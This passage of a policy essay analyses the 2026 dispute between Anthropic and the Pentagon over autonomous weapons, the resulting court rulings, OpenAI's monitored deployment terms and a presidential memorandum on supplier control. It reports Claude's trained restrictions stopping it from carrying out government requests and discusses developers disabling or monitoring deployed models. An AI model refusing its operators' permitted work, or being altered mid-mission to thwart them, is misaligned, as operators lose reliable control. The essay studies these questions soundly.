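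None of these surveys asked people to name the highest rate of wrongful shootings they would accept. The nearest evidence is a survey in China, reported by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu in 2019, in which people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. If people felt the same about the sentry, and guards fired on 8% of harmless cars, the sentry would have to fire on no more than about 2%. People at a checkpoint have not chosen the risk, so they could reasonably ask for a lower rate.

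### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US military had a dispute of this kind in 2026. The military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

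Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy and thought fully autonomous ones might become so. But he wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the safeguards and oversight such weapons needed did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

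Joint research might have produced a better system and trials that both sides trusted. In the model's terms, it could have narrowed the gap between their estimates of q even if their values stayed the same. Amodei had different reasons for the ban on mass surveillance, arguing that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, so more reliable software would not make it acceptable.

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to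 force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei said the two threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

In a memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said that in December the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, planners had good reason to object, because a commander can work with a limit known in advance but not with one that depends on reaching a company by telephone during a battle.

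The fear of tampering had less support. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, or see what users ask it. A deployed model also does not change by itself. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before use and compare its behaviour with human responses, without Anthropic's supervision. The government did not explain in the record why those tests would miss a hidden fault.

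The same facts also weaken Anthropic's position, because its restrictions were only contractual and it had no technical means of checking whether the military obeyed them. A developer that can't check this has to trust its customer completely or refuse the sale.

### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with.

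Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. They reached opposite results:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the first statute. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.
- On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the second statute. As Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports, the judges gave more weight to the military's need to obtain AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.
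- On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused the statute. By the government's own admission, Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only complaint specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust.
- On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the second statute by two votes to one.

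In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would do what the Pentagon needed. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out government requests. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The court held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

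The courts drew different conclusions from some of the same events. Lin found that Claude refused requests at one health agency because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation abroad. The statutes also differ. The first covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the second is easier to apply to an American company because it covers sabotage and other manipulation by "any person".

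The exclusion was still in force in early December. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that even before the second ruling, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that on 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court does not appear to have answered yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

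No court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. The litigation may settle how far the government can punish a supplier that refuses its terms, but it will not produce an error rate for Claude or a test of its reliability.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement that accepted the phrase Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that the department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.

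Yet OpenAI also announced limits that resemble Anthropic's. Its technology may not direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions about people, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports. OpenAI enforces these limits partly by running the models only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, where they might control a weapon. It also operates its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and says this lets it check independently that the limits are followed.

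This arrangement restricts the model's use technically and lets the developer monitor it, which addresses distrust much better than a written promise that nobody can check. But a model can control a weapon without being inside it. The checkpoint sentry in the example stands in one place and could send its pictures to a data centre by cable, so a cloud-only rule would not by itself prevent OpenAI's model from being used in it. The classifiers would have to recognise that a request to assess an approaching car was really a request to decide whether to shoot. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

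OpenAI believed its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot easily check this. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records about the military's dealings with four AI companies, which The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier that can monitor how the department uses its model and rejected one that cannot. This may be because OpenAI granted general permission first and built its limits around it, so the department could say that the law set the terms. OpenAI itself told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk.

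### New terms for suppliers

The presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House told national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies.

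The rule about modifications helps validation because software changes can make earlier tests out of date. But a supplier that discovers the sentry mistakes foil blankets for bombs would need the government's approval to correct the fault or switch the sentry off. Contracts should therefore name an official who can approve an emergency shutdown within minutes.

The memorandum applies less clearly to a machine that refuses orders by design, such as an artificial moral agent that would not fire on a hospital. A better reading is that a refusal the government has tested and approved belongs to the system, although the agent could also be described as a product whose maker has kept the power to prevent its use. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, supports the first reading because it forbids companies to disable, degrade or modify a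 system "without prior approval". OpenAI's updates to its own classifiers would seem to need approval as well.

The memorandum does not mention limits on use that a company negotiates before signing a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), nonetheless expects the termination clause to affect companies that want such limits. If so, a developer could lose its existing contracts for asking the army to go more slowly.

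Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense suggests an exception could cover Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency uses. The same provision might allow the joint reliability research that Anthropic offered in February.

### Reliability and authority

Asking what evidence would change each side's mind can help separate the two disagreements. If Anthropic's models passed demanding trials and the military had proper safeguards, the company's stated objection to autonomous weapons would largely disappear. If the models failed, the Pentagon might well agree not to put them in weapons, but would still insist that the decision was its own. So the two sides could have agreed on q and the threshold and still not have signed a contract.

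Anthropic cited Claude's unpredictability as a reason not to let it fire weapons. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas cited the same trait in support of the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude, saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But if unpredictability makes a model unsafe to rely on, replacing it with another company's language model does not solve the problem, because the replacement has to pass the same trials.

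The government has a strong claim to direct military operations because its leaders answer to voters, its commanders bear the legal duties, and a company cannot see the battlefield. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and would let those most accountable to the public set the terms of war. A developer has a narrower but also strong claim to decide which uses it will certify its model for, because it knows how the model fails. It can refuse to certify a use without taking over military policy, just as an engineer can refuse to certify a bridge for heavy lorries without taking over transport policy.

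These claims conflict less than the dispute suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Lin found that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch to another. The developer can therefore decide what to sell and for which uses, and the government can decide whether to buy on those terms, but neither should be able to change the terms during a mission.

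A contract could go further and make a restriction expire once the system meets a set standard of evidence. The developer of the sentry might forbid unsupervised firing until the sentry has passed four trials run by a body that neither side controls. The restriction would then lapse without anyone's permission, so the planner would know exactly what was needed and the developer could not veto the change. The independent body would need access to the model's known faults. Advisers embedded in the company, as Wood and Hamilton propose, could help to find those faults early. This would work for limits based on reliability but not for Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, which no trial could lift.

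A cautious developer cannot slow an army down for long if others will sell. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. Suppose eight developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a bad sentry ready for use. The chance that at least one offers a bad one for sale is about 57%. The army would then buy from whichever company was most optimistic or least worried about wrongful shootings. A regulator that set one risk tolerance for every supplier would prevent this, and careful companies would no longer lose contracts for asking for two more trials.
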